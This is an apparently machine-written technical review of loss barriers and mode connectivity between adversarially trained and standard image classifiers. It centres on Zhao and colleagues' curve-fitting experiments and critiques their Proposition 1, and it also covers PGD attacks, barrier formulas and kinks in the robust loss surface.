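# Loss Barriers Between Adversarially Trained and Standard Neural Networks

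## Adversarial training, loss surfaces and how a barrier is measured

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the examples. It is 0 for a network that is always right and certain, and about 2.3 for one that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If the loss is treated as the height of the ground at each point, the resulting landscape is called the loss surface, and training moves the network downhill on it.

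Standard training uses only unaltered examples. An attacker who knows the resulting network's weights can make it misclassify an image by altering the image slightly, often imperceptibly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

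The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images instead. The resulting "robust" network resists many such attacks but tends to do worse on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network given standard training.

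A standard network and a robust network with the same architecture are two points in the same weight space. They may lie in one low region of the loss surface, or a ridge may separate them. The height of that ridge is the loss barrier. Its measured value depends a good deal on the choice of loss, path and reference level.

### Clean loss and robust loss

Write $w$ for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example. The clean loss is the average over unaltered examples:

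$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(w; x, y)\big]$$

For the robust loss, an attacker first adds to each image the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most harm. No pixel value may change by more than the attack budget $\varepsilon$, for colour images usually 8/255 of the full range:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(w; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

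The clean and robust losses each define a surface over the same weight space. The attacker can always choose $\delta = 0$, so the robust surface is never below the clean one. A point that is low on the robust surface is therefore also low on the clean surface, but low clean loss doesn't rule out a very high robust loss, as the MNIST network shows.

Standard training minimises $L_{\text{clean}}$. Adversarial training minimises $L_{\text{robust}}$, which makes it a min-max problem with an outer minimisation over weights and an inner maximisation over perturbations for every image.

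Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The normal substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that works in short steps. It starts from a random point within the budget around the image. With the weights fixed, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and then moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Any pixel that has left the permitted range goes back to the edge of it. Then the cycle repeats:

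$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x \ell(w; x_k, y)\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ denotes projection back onto the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

After the attack, adversarial training treats the altered image as an ordinary training example and takes a gradient descent step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maximisers, but real networks satisfy neither condition. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the robust loss on training data fell steadily.

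PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, so every robust loss measured with it is a lower bound on the true one. Some evidence suggests the bound is reasonably close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Longer attacks are still stronger, however, and their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps but 45.8% against twenty. Robust losses from two papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used comparable attacks.

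### Lines, basins and curves

The simplest path between two networks $w_A$ and $w_B$ is the straight line

$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w_A + t\,w_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

on which every weight slides at a constant rate from its value in one network to its value in the other. Each $t$ gives a complete network that one can run and test. For separately trained networks the middle of the line is usually dreadful. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined two standard networks of the VGG-16 type, a 16-layer image classifier, and found a test error of 90% at the centre. On CIFAR-10 that is blind guessing.

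A barrier can appear even between two networks that start from the same random weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of one untrained network on the same data, but with different random data orders and different random image alterations such as flips. In all but their smallest network, the error on the straight line between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing. The rise disappeared if the copies shared an early part of training before they were split. Sharing about 3% of the training run was enough for ResNet-20, a small network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 20% on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with far more classes. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error doesn't rise appreciably on the line between them, and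 a basin is a region in which this holds for any two points. Shared training thus makes a barrier less likely, which matters when one network is a further-trained version of another.

In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths of low loss between trained networks. This challenged the view that each trained network sits at the bottom of an isolated valley, which high loss along the straight lines between networks had seemed to support. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moved each intermediate network downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more where the loss along the path still had bumps. For modern architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image in a hundred classes), the training loss along the final path stayed close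 to its value at the ends.

Garipov and colleagues used a simpler device, and the later work on robustness has borrowed it. A quadratic Bezier curve has two fixed ends and one movable set of weights $c$:

$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\,w_A + 2t(1-t)\,c + t^2\,w_B$$

At $t = \tfrac12$ the network's weights are $\tfrac14 w_A + \tfrac12 c + \tfrac14 w_B$, so the curve bends towards $c$ without passing through it. If $c$ starts at the midpoint of $w_A$ and $w_B$, the curve starts as a straight line, and training then bends it towards lower loss.

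The curve is trained much like a network. Each step draws a random $t$ between 0 and 1, builds the network $w(t)$, computes its loss on a batch of data and adjusts $c$ to lower that loss, while the ends of the curve stay fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient for $c$ is the gradient for the network's weights times $2t(1-t)$, so draws near the middle move $c$ most. For the VGG-16 pair with 90% error on the straight line, the highest test error on the trained curve was 7.01%, no higher than the error at the worse of its two ends. The curve was about one and a half times as long as the line.

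Garipov and colleagues also found that low-loss paths are not unique. They fitted two paths, each made of two straight segments, between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, and initialized both bends at the same point. After training, the bends were 29.6 units apart in weight space, compared with 50 units between the endpoints, so there are evidently many low-loss paths between two standard networks.

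The procedure works with any loss. We can fit $c$ to the clean loss, which gives a clean-trained path, or to the robust loss with a fresh PGD attack at every step, which gives a robust-trained path. We can plot either loss along either path. If the robust loss rises along a clean-trained path, another path between the same two networks might avoid the rise, because the fitting did not penalize robust loss. Fitting lowers the average loss over the curve, but a barrier depends on the highest loss, so a curve with a low average can still have a narrow peak.

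### Many weight settings for one function

The loss can also be high along the straight line between two networks merely because their neurons are ordered differently. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. In matrix terms, the layer's weights $W_l$ become $PW_l$ and the next layer's weights $W_{l+1}$ become $W_{l+1}P^{-1}$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix. A layer of ten neurons already has 3,628,800 orderings, and practical layers have hundreds of neurons, so an astronomical number of points in weight space represent the same function. Halfway between a network and a reordered copy of itself, each neuron is the average of two unrelated ones, so the loss can be high even though the two networks compute the same function. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance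 in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this explains most barriers between standard networks, and that most solutions would share one basin after a suitable reordering. Algorithms that search for the right order have since given the conjecture a good deal of support, beginning with *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which contains the first barrier-free straight line between two independently trained ResNets. Reordering may not be the full explanation, since Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be connected by a straight line with almost no barrier without it.

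Rescaling has a similar effect. A toy network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ is correct when $uv = 1$. The settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both satisfy this, but their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), has a product of about 25.5. More extreme pairs make the midpoint error arbitrarily large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) extends the result to a broad class of multi-layer networks, showing that the straight-line barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large. In practice, rescaling probably matters less than reordering. Entezari and colleagues point out that ordinary training tends towards weights of balanced size but does not favour any particular ordering.

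### Two formulas for the height of a barrier

Frankle and colleagues measured the highest point on the path against the mean of the two ends. They worked with error rates, at 30 evenly spaced points, and treated anything under 2% as no barrier. For a loss $L$, their formula reads

$$B_{\text{mean}} = \max_t L(w(t)) - \tfrac12\big[L(w_A) + L(w_B)\big]$$

Entezari and colleagues replaced the single mean with a sloping baseline, the straight-line interpolation between the two endpoint losses:

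$$B_{\text{linear}} = \max_t \Big\{ L(w(t)) - \big[(1-t)L(w_A) + t\,L(w_B)\big] \Big\}$$

The formulas agree when the endpoints have equal loss, but otherwise the mean formula counts the gap between them as part of the barrier. For this reason, *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) and *Model Merging* (2026), which use the mean formula, define the barrier only for endpoints with approximately equal losses. The sloping baseline is also widely used, for instance by Ito and colleagues.

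Two standard networks of the same kind easily meet the condition, but a standard and a robust network do not, at least in robust loss. In a hypothetical case, the robust loss falls in a straight line from 5.0 at the standard network to 1.5 at the robust one. The mean formula subtracts the average of the two end losses from the highest loss on the path, which gives a barrier of 5.0 − 3.25 = 1.75. The linear formula gives 0, which fits the ordinary sense of a barrier, since the loss only falls on the way from the standard network to the robust one.

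If the loss at the midpoint rises to 5.5, with straight segments on either side, both formulas give a barrier of 5.5 − 3.25 = 2.25, because the interpolated baseline at the midpoint equals the mean of the endpoint losses. Under the mean formula, however, the barrier was already 1.75 before the midpoint was raised, while under the linear formula it was 0.

The linear formula also has a flaw, because it can give a large barrier for a path on which the loss never rises. For example, if the robust loss stays at 5.0 for nine tenths of the path and then falls sharply to 1.5, the baseline is 1.85 just before the fall, so the formula gives 3.15. This is more than it gives for the path with the real hill.

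| Robust loss along the path (invented) | Mean formula | Linear formula | Climb above the higher end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline from 5.0 to 1.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise to 5.5 at the midpoint, then decline | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Flat at 5.0 until nine tenths of the way, then a sharp fall | 1.75 | 3.15 | 0 |

When the endpoint losses differ this much, a single barrier value is hard to interpret without the plotted curve or the endpoint losses. On a curved path, the sloping baseline also depends on how $t$ varies along the curve, so assigning different values of $t$ to the same networks can change the measured barrier.

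A path includes its endpoints, so if the standard network has a robust loss of 5.0, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, every path from it reaches at least 5.0, even a curved one. No experiment is needed to show that a path from this network can't have low robust loss throughout. The open question is whether the robust loss along the path rises above its starting value, or above a steady decline from that value.

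Both networks classify most unaltered images correctly, so both have fairly low clean loss, and the question remains whether a path of low clean loss connects them. The adversarially trained network's clean loss is usually somewhat higher, so the sloping baseline is preferable here too.

A barrier can also appear in the loss but hardly at all in the error. When Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of very wide networks, the averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals but had visibly higher loss. The difference came from how confident the averaged networks were. Rescaling each one's outputs by a single constant, which changes no predicted label, reduced the loss barrier almost to zero.

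### Measuring without manufacturing a barrier, or missing one

Robust loss is measured with perturbations made against the network being tested, so each network on a path needs its own attack. Reusing images altered to fool the network at one end would take less computation, but it would make intermediate networks look much safer than they are and could hide a real barrier. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Mądry and colleagues, for example, a robust network kept 86.0% accuracy on images altered to fool a standard network, but 50.0% on images altered by the same seven-step method to fool the robust network itself. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran paths from standard to robust networks and attacked nine evenly spaced networks on each path separately, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.

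Batch normalisation, which most modern image networks use, causes a different error. It shifts and rescales each internal signal by that signal's mean and standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images, and at test time it uses averages stored during training. A network in the middle of a path was never trained, so it has no stored averages, and those of the endpoints do not match its signals. Garipov and colleagues handled this with one extra pass over the data for every point they tested.

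Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, worked out why borrowed statistics fail. Suppose two corresponding neurons, one from each network, have signals with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, a typical value even after one has matched up the neurons. In the first layer, the midpoint network's signal is the average of the two, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4)\operatorname{Var}(X_1) = 0.7\,\operatorname{Var}(X_1)$$

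That is a loss of 30% in one layer, and it compounds across layers. Jordan and colleagues found that the variance had fallen by more than a factor of ten by the last layers of a VGG network and a ResNet-50, so the networks could barely distinguish between images. Restoring the statistics to the level of the endpoints cut the barrier between two matched ResNet-50s on ImageNet from 76% to 20%, so most of that barrier came from a mismatch of scale that a simple correction removes. For robust loss, researchers also have to choose and report whether the extra pass uses clean or attacked images, because the two may give different statistics.

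Finding a low-loss path between two networks proves that they are connected, but finding only a high-loss path is weak evidence that they are not, because a lower path may exist. Draxler and colleagues note that their method can get stuck on a path with a spuriously high peak, so the peak loss it finds is only an upper bound on the lowest possible one. They worked around this by replacing bad direct paths with detours through a third network, since joining a low path from A to B with a low path from B to C gives a low path from A to C.

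In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) tried to join two copies of NanoCLIP, a small model that matches images to captions. The chain method of Draxler and colleagues, adapted to this model, produced a path whose training loss peaked at 6.69. Yao and colleagues' own method, which moves the network a few layers at a time and retrains after each move, kept the loss at or below 0.09. Anyone who used only the first method would have reported a large barrier where there was none. Yao and colleagues add that the curve-fitting procedure of Garipov and colleagues also sometimes fails to find a low-loss path, and that its released code contains an error.

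A path found by search can still have a high loss between the points where it was tested. Zhao and colleagues tested robust loss at nine points per path, which could miss a narrow peak, while Garipov and colleagues tested clean loss at 121. To check for missed peaks, Yao and colleagues tested twenty extra networks between each pair of neighbouring points on their NanoCLIP path, and the maximum training loss rose by less than 5.3%. A straight line between two given sets of weights requires no search, so a high loss measured on it shows that the line has a barrier, although the barrier may disappear if the neurons in one network are reordered.

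## A path from a standard network to a robust one

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether a low-loss path runs from a standard network to a robust one. Most of the paper is about repairing networks that an attacker has tampered with. The tests on robust networks take up one section and several appendices.

Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images and a VGG network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Their standard networks classified 86% and 88% of unaltered test images correctly, which is modest for this architecture, since the VGG-16 pair that Garipov and colleagues connected reached about 93%. The robust networks came from adversarial training with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. Zhao and colleagues formed three pairs: two standard networks, a standard and a robust network, and two robust networks.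 They trained the members of each pair independently, so no pair had the shared early training that tends to remove barriers.

For each pair they fitted a quadratic Bezier curve to the clean loss, with 100 passes through the training images. They then took the networks at $t = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$ and attacked each one on the whole test set, with the same attack as in training. By the Bezier formula, the weights at $t = 0.1$ are

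$$0.81\,w_A + 0.18\,c + 0.01\,w_B$$

so the first network they tested already differs noticeably from the endpoint. The endpoints themselves are not among the nine.

### Paths fitted to the clean loss

The clean loss showed no barrier for any of the three pairs. On the standard-robust path, it was higher at the robust end because the robust network has a higher clean error. A curve of low clean loss therefore joins a standard network to a robust one, at least for this architecture.

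The robust loss along the same curves formed a hill on every path. The hill was lowest between the two standard networks and higher when at least one end was robust. Zhao and colleagues plot the hills but give no numerical heights, so the result only ranks them. On CIFAR-100, the clean loss was again flat and the robust loss again formed a hill, both between two standard networks and between a standard and a robust one. They did not join two robust networks there, because adversarial training works less well on CIFAR-100.

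The hill between two robust networks arises because fitting the curve does not optimize for robustness, so a network in the middle of the curve can easily be about as vulnerable as one from standard training.

The repair experiments in the same paper show how quickly such a fit can remove a property that both endpoints share. Zhao and colleagues joined two VGG networks that each had a backdoor. A small white patch in the corner of an image made either network choose the attacker's class at least 98% of the time. They fitted the curve to 2,500 images without the patch and did nothing to target the backdoor. A tenth of the way along the curve, the patch worked on only 1.1% of images, while accuracy on clean images was still 88%.

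If clean-trained curves generally pass through networks about as vulnerable as standard ones, the robust loss must rise much more along a curve between two robust networks than along one between two standard networks. This matches the reported order of the hills. It would also mean that the hill between two robust networks mostly results from fitting the curve to the clean loss, and is weak evidence about the robust loss surface.

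The hill between two standard networks is harder to explain, because the networks in the middle have a higher robust loss than either end but the same clean loss. They may be more confident in their wrong answers on attacked images. PGD already fools a standard network on most images, and beyond that point the robust loss mainly measures how little probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it can keep rising without any further mistakes. Zhao and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate as well as the loss, and noted that a curvature measure with nearly the same shape as the robust loss need not follow the error rate on attacked images, so robust loss and robust error evidently don't always rise and fall together along a path.

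*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the same point with a more dramatic example, but its losses and accuracies must come from different attacks or different images. It reports two adversarially trained networks whose mean losses under attack differ by only 0.052, while their robust accuracies differ by nearly 60 percentage points. Both losses are below 0.45. But a network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. The weaker network classified only 8.35% of attacked images correctly, so its mean loss on those images must be at least 0.63. The example therefore doesn't show how far loss and accuracy can diverge under a single attack.

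The height of the hill on the standard-robust path depends on the baseline, because the two ends have such different robust losses. The ends of the path between two standard networks have similar robust losses, so a hill there is a real rise above both. One can reasonably expect some rise near the standard end of the standard-robust path too, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how much of the more pronounced hill is due to this rise and how much to the gap between the endpoints.

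### Paths fitted to the robust loss

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a second set of curves to the robust loss, which amounts to adversarially training a whole curve instead of a single network. The loss barrier disappeared between two robust networks and between two standard networks, but it remained between a standard and a robust network. They concluded that "there is always a loss barrier between non-robust and robust models", whichever loss is used to fit the path.

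Their criterion weakens this conclusion. They cite the small variance of the loss and the flat success rate of the attack along the path as evidence that the other two pairs have no barrier. A path from a standard network to a robust one can't pass that test, because its robust loss has to fall from a high value to a low one and so varies a lot even if it never rises. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the robust loss along the path rises above that of the standard network, which is the comparison that matters. Until someone publishes the endpoint values alongside the curve, part or all of this barrier could be the difference in robust loss between the two networks.

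One remark in the same appendix counts against the gap as a full explanation. The attack succeeded less often along the robust-trained paths between two networks of the same kind than along the one between a standard network and a robust one. This was true even when both networks were standard and therefore vulnerable, although the endpoints alone would suggest that a path with one robust end should resist the attack better than a path with none.

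Both ends of the path between two standard networks have high robust loss. If the networks between them resist attack fairly well, as the low attack success rate indicates, then the first part of the path runs from a standard network to a robust one, though Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this. The robust loss starts high, falls somewhere before $t = 0.1$ and stays nearly level after that.

This path leads to a robust network, but not to the one that Zhao and colleagues had trained separately. They found that a robust-trained curve can join two robust networks without a loss barrier, so a second curve of this kind might connect the middle of the first path to the separately trained robust network. If it did, the robust loss along the combined route would fall from the standard network's level to a low one and stay there. Draxler and colleagues used this kind of detour to get around spurious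 peaks in the clean loss.

The argument has two weak points. Nobody measured the robust loss between $t = 0$ and $t = 0.1$, so there could be a narrow peak in that range. Also, the second part of the path would start from a network on a fitted curve, whereas Zhao and colleagues connected networks that had each been adversarially trained. Even so, the appendix gives about as much reason to expect a path without a barrier as to rule one out.

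### Robust loss and curvature in the image

Zhao and colleagues tried to explain the loss barriers using the input Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, for one image and one network. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the matrix is 3,072 × 3,072. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves upwards most sharply. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is large, a small change to the image in that direction can raise the loss quickly.

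Zhao and colleagues computed this number by power iteration, which avoids writing out the whole Hessian. The method starts with an arbitrary direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, which turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature. Each multiplication requires only gradients. They continued until the relative error was 1 in 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the robust loss along each path, averaged over the test set. A value of 1 means that plotting one quantity against the other gives a rising straight line.

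| Endpoints | Images | Path fitted to | Hill in robust loss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and standard | CIFAR-10 | Clean loss | Yes, the lowest | 0.71 |
| Standard and robust | CIFAR-10 | Clean loss | Yes | 0.88 |
| Robust and robust | CIFAR-10 | Clean loss | Yes | 0.86 |
| Standard and standard | CIFAR-10 | Robust loss | No | 0.98 |
| Standard and robust | CIFAR-10 | Robust loss | Yes | 0.98 |
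| Robust and robust | CIFAR-10 | Robust loss | No | 0.94 |
| Standard and standard | CIFAR-100 | Clean loss | Yes | 0.74 |
| Standard and robust | CIFAR-100 | Clean loss | Yes | 0.98 |

The correlations are all high, but high correlations are easy to get along a path. Neighbouring networks on a smooth curve are similar, so a handful of them provides fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Any two quantities that both peak once in the middle of the path will correlate strongly, whatever causes the peaks, and so will two that both decline from one end of a standard-robust path to the other. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so it can reach 0.98 on a path where the robust loss hardly varies.

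### The proof of Proposition 1

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which the robust loss along a path rises and falls in proportion to $\lambda_{\max}$. The main condition is that the clean loss is constant along the path, and the flat clean-loss curves seem to support this.

The proof starts from a second-order approximation of the loss near an image $x$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and $H$ for the input Hessian. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

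$$\ell(w; x+\delta) \approx \ell(w; x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An attacker who may move the image by a distance $\varepsilon$, and who ignores curvature, therefore chooses $\delta = \varepsilon u$ with $u = g/\|g\|$. Inserting this gives

$$\text{robust loss} \approx \ell(w; x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\| + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu$$

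The three terms are the clean loss, a contribution from the slope and a contribution from the curvature along the gradient.

Zhao and colleagues then compare two neighbouring networks on the path. They assume that the clean losses are equal, so the first term cancels. They differentiate both sides of this equality with respect to $x$ and get equal gradients, so the slope term also cancels, leaving only the curvature term. If the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature, $u^{\top}Hu$ equals $\lambda_{\max}$, and the two networks' robust losses differ by $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the difference in their $\lambda_{\max}$.

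The proof fails at the differentiation step. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. For example, $0.1 + 10\delta$ and $0.1 + 50\delta$ both equal 0.1 at $\delta = 0$. Differentiating an equation with respect to $x$ is valid only if the equation holds for every input in some neighbourhood of the image, not just for the image itself.

If the clean losses agree throughout a neighbourhood, the two networks' input Hessians are equal there too, so $\lambda_{\max}$ doesn't change along the path. Within the second-order approximation, the robust loss doesn't change either, and no barrier can arise. The assumption that removes the slope term therefore also removes the effect that the proposition was meant to explain.

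If the clean losses agree only at the images themselves, the slope term remains, and it may well be larger than the curvature term. As an invented example, take two networks that both have a clean loss of 0.1 on some image and an input curvature of 100 along the gradient, but whose gradients have lengths 10 and 50. For an attack of size 0.03, the curvature adds $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.03^2 = 0.045$ to both robust losses. The slope adds 0.3 to one and 1.5 to the other, giving totals of 0.445 and 1.645. The difference of 1.2 comes entirely from the slope.

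The experiments don't establish even this weaker agreement. Mode connectivity means that the average clean loss stays roughly constant along the path, but the loss on any single image can still go up or down.

One smaller gap is that the proof requires the gradient to align almost perfectly with the direction of strongest curvature. Suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, which counts as close alignment, and no direction has negative curvature. The curvature along the gradient can then be anywhere from 81% to 100% of $\lambda_{\max}$. But $\lambda_{\max}$ may differ between neighbouring networks by much less than 19%, so the argument can't determine which of the two has the higher robust loss.

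The proof also uses Euclidean distance to measure the perturbation, whereas the attack in the experiments limits the change to each pixel separately. To first order, the strongest such attack shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues argue that the result carries over because rescaling doesn't affect a correlation. But the vector of signs is generally not a rescaled gradient, because it points in a different direction.

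Later evidence suggests that the slope term matters in practice. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image classifier than VGG, trained on unaltered images with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, was 52.48%, only 3.64 percentage points below that of an adversarially trained network. The penalty may also have reduced curvature, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of slope and curvature, but it makes it hard to assume that the slope term cancels out.

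The correlations are measurements, so they don't depend on the proof. Along these paths, robust loss and input curvature tend to rise and fall together. The simplest explanation may be that when a network is vulnerable to small changes in an image, its loss is both steep and strongly curved around that image. In that case $\lambda_{\max}$ would track the robust loss even if the slope caused most of the increase in loss under attack.

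### How much "not connected" can mean

Zhao and colleagues write that a standard and a robust network are "indeed not connected in their respective loss landscapes", and they regard the hill as geometrical evidence that robustness has an unavoidable drawback. However, their own curve connects the two networks in the clean loss. In the robust loss, any path from a standard network starts high, so it cannot be low throughout. This leaves the narrower claim that the robust loss must rise along the way, and the evidence for it comes from one way of drawing curves between a few networks.

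A quadratic Bezier curve has only one movable point, so the early and late parts of the path can't adjust separately. For this reason, *SAM-on-the-Curve* (Calatrava, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a cubic curve, which has two. A standard-robust pair seems to need that freedom more than most, because robust loss should fall quickly near the standard end and stay low near the robust end.

More effort can also lower the peak loss on a path. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) used a different search method to find a path between standard ResNet-18 networks, first with a training-loss tolerance of 0.04. Further tuning and computation brought the highest training loss on such a path below 0.006. Those figures are for clean loss, where low paths are comparatively easy to find. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated fits for robust loss, although they repeated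 one of their backdoor experiments ten times with different starting points and learning rates.

They also did not match the neurons of the two networks before joining them, so some of the barrier could come from the order in which each network stores its neurons. This is plausible because Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, greatly reduced the robust-loss barrier between pairs of robust networks by reordering neurons first, though they did not try a standard-robust pair.

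The choice of architecture may matter as well. Zhao and colleagues used ResNets elsewhere in their paper, but their robust-loss curves are all for VGG, and the two types can differ. Calatrava and colleagues joined pairs of standard networks with curves trained on clean images, then tested the midpoints on severely blurred images. Depending on the kind of blur, the midpoint's loss was 0.22 to 0.54 above the average of the endpoints for ResNet-18, and 0.03 to 0.63 below it for a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. They tested only one pair of each type, and blur is a much milder test than an attack. Width may matter too. Ito and colleagues found that averages of two standard networks improve steadily as the networks get wider, but Zhao and colleagues did not vary the width.

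Later work has mostly studied paths between two robust networks, and no one seems to have directly replicated the findings on the standard-robust path. As of September 2026, Calatrava and colleagues still listed PGD attacks along a path as future work, even for standard networks.

The closest recent result concerns catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure of adversarial training in which a network keeps a low loss against the attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows straight lines from a running average of the weights, which is still robust, to the current weights as they collapse. It tests twelve pairs, taken 100 training batches apart during the collapse, with a fresh attack at every point tested. Along each line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness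 to ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%, most steeply from about 60–80% of the way along.

As on the clean-trained paths of Zhao and colleagues, one loss is nearly flat while robustness changes greatly, but here robustness drops towards one end, with no hill in between. A straight line can therefore connect a robust and a non-robust network without a barrier in the training loss. However, these two networks come from the same training run and lie close together, which makes a barrier much less likely than between independently trained networks.

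## How the strength of the attack changes the loss surface

Zhao and colleagues measured all their paths at one attack budget, $\varepsilon = 8/255$. At a budget of zero the robust loss is the clean loss, so raising $\varepsilon$ from zero gradually turns the clean surface into the robust one. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues varied the budget in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), going up to 0.4 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and up to 8/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As the budget grew, the surface became rougher and harder to train on, and flat paths between trained networks became harder to find.

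### Why a maximum over images creates kinks

If the network has smooth activation functions, the loss on a fixed altered image changes smoothly with the weights. The robust loss is the maximum loss over all the images the attacker may choose, and a tiny change in the weights can switch which image is worst. The two images have the same loss at the switching point, so the robust loss is continuous there. But their losses usually have different slopes at that point, so the gradient jumps and the surface has a kink.

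Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight $\theta$, a single input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$, which is low when $\theta x$ is far below zero. The attacker may move $x$ anywhere between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\theta$ is positive, the worst input is $1+\varepsilon$, and if $\theta$ is negative, it is $1-\varepsilon$. One formula covers both cases:

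$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+\exp(\theta + \varepsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

At $\theta = 0$, the slope of the loss is $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the left and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the right. Without an attack, both slopes are 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, they are 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss has a kink at zero. It still falls as $\theta$ decreases below zero, and training can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

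With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss now rises on both sides of $\theta = 0$, which has become the minimum. A model with $\theta = 0$ ignores its input and always predicts 50/50, so its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. No other value of $\theta$ gives a lower loss, because an attacker with a budget above 1 can reverse the sign of the input, here from 1 to −0.2.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with several classes: above some budget, setting all weights to zero minimises the robust loss. If the budget is at least as large as the largest pixel value, the attacker can blank out the image. A linear classifier without constant terms gives every class the same score on a blank image, so its robust loss can't be lower than it would be with all weights at zero. A budget of 8/255 is far too small for this, and the theorem doesn't cover deep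 networks, so for ordinary image classifiers the kinks matter more than the collapse to a constant classifier.

### How far the gradient can jump

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 2 limits the size of the jumps. It assumes that, for any fixed image, the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the weights, and by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image. Then for any two networks $w_1$ and $w_2$,

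$$\|\nabla L_{\text{robust}}(w_1) - \nabla L_{\text{robust}}(w_2)\| \le \beta\,\|w_1 - w_2\| + 2\varepsilon L$$

The proof first moves from $w_1$ to $w_2$ while holding the altered image fixed, which gives the first term. It then replaces the worst image for $w_1$ with the worst image for $w_2$. This gives the second term, because both images lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original and so are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

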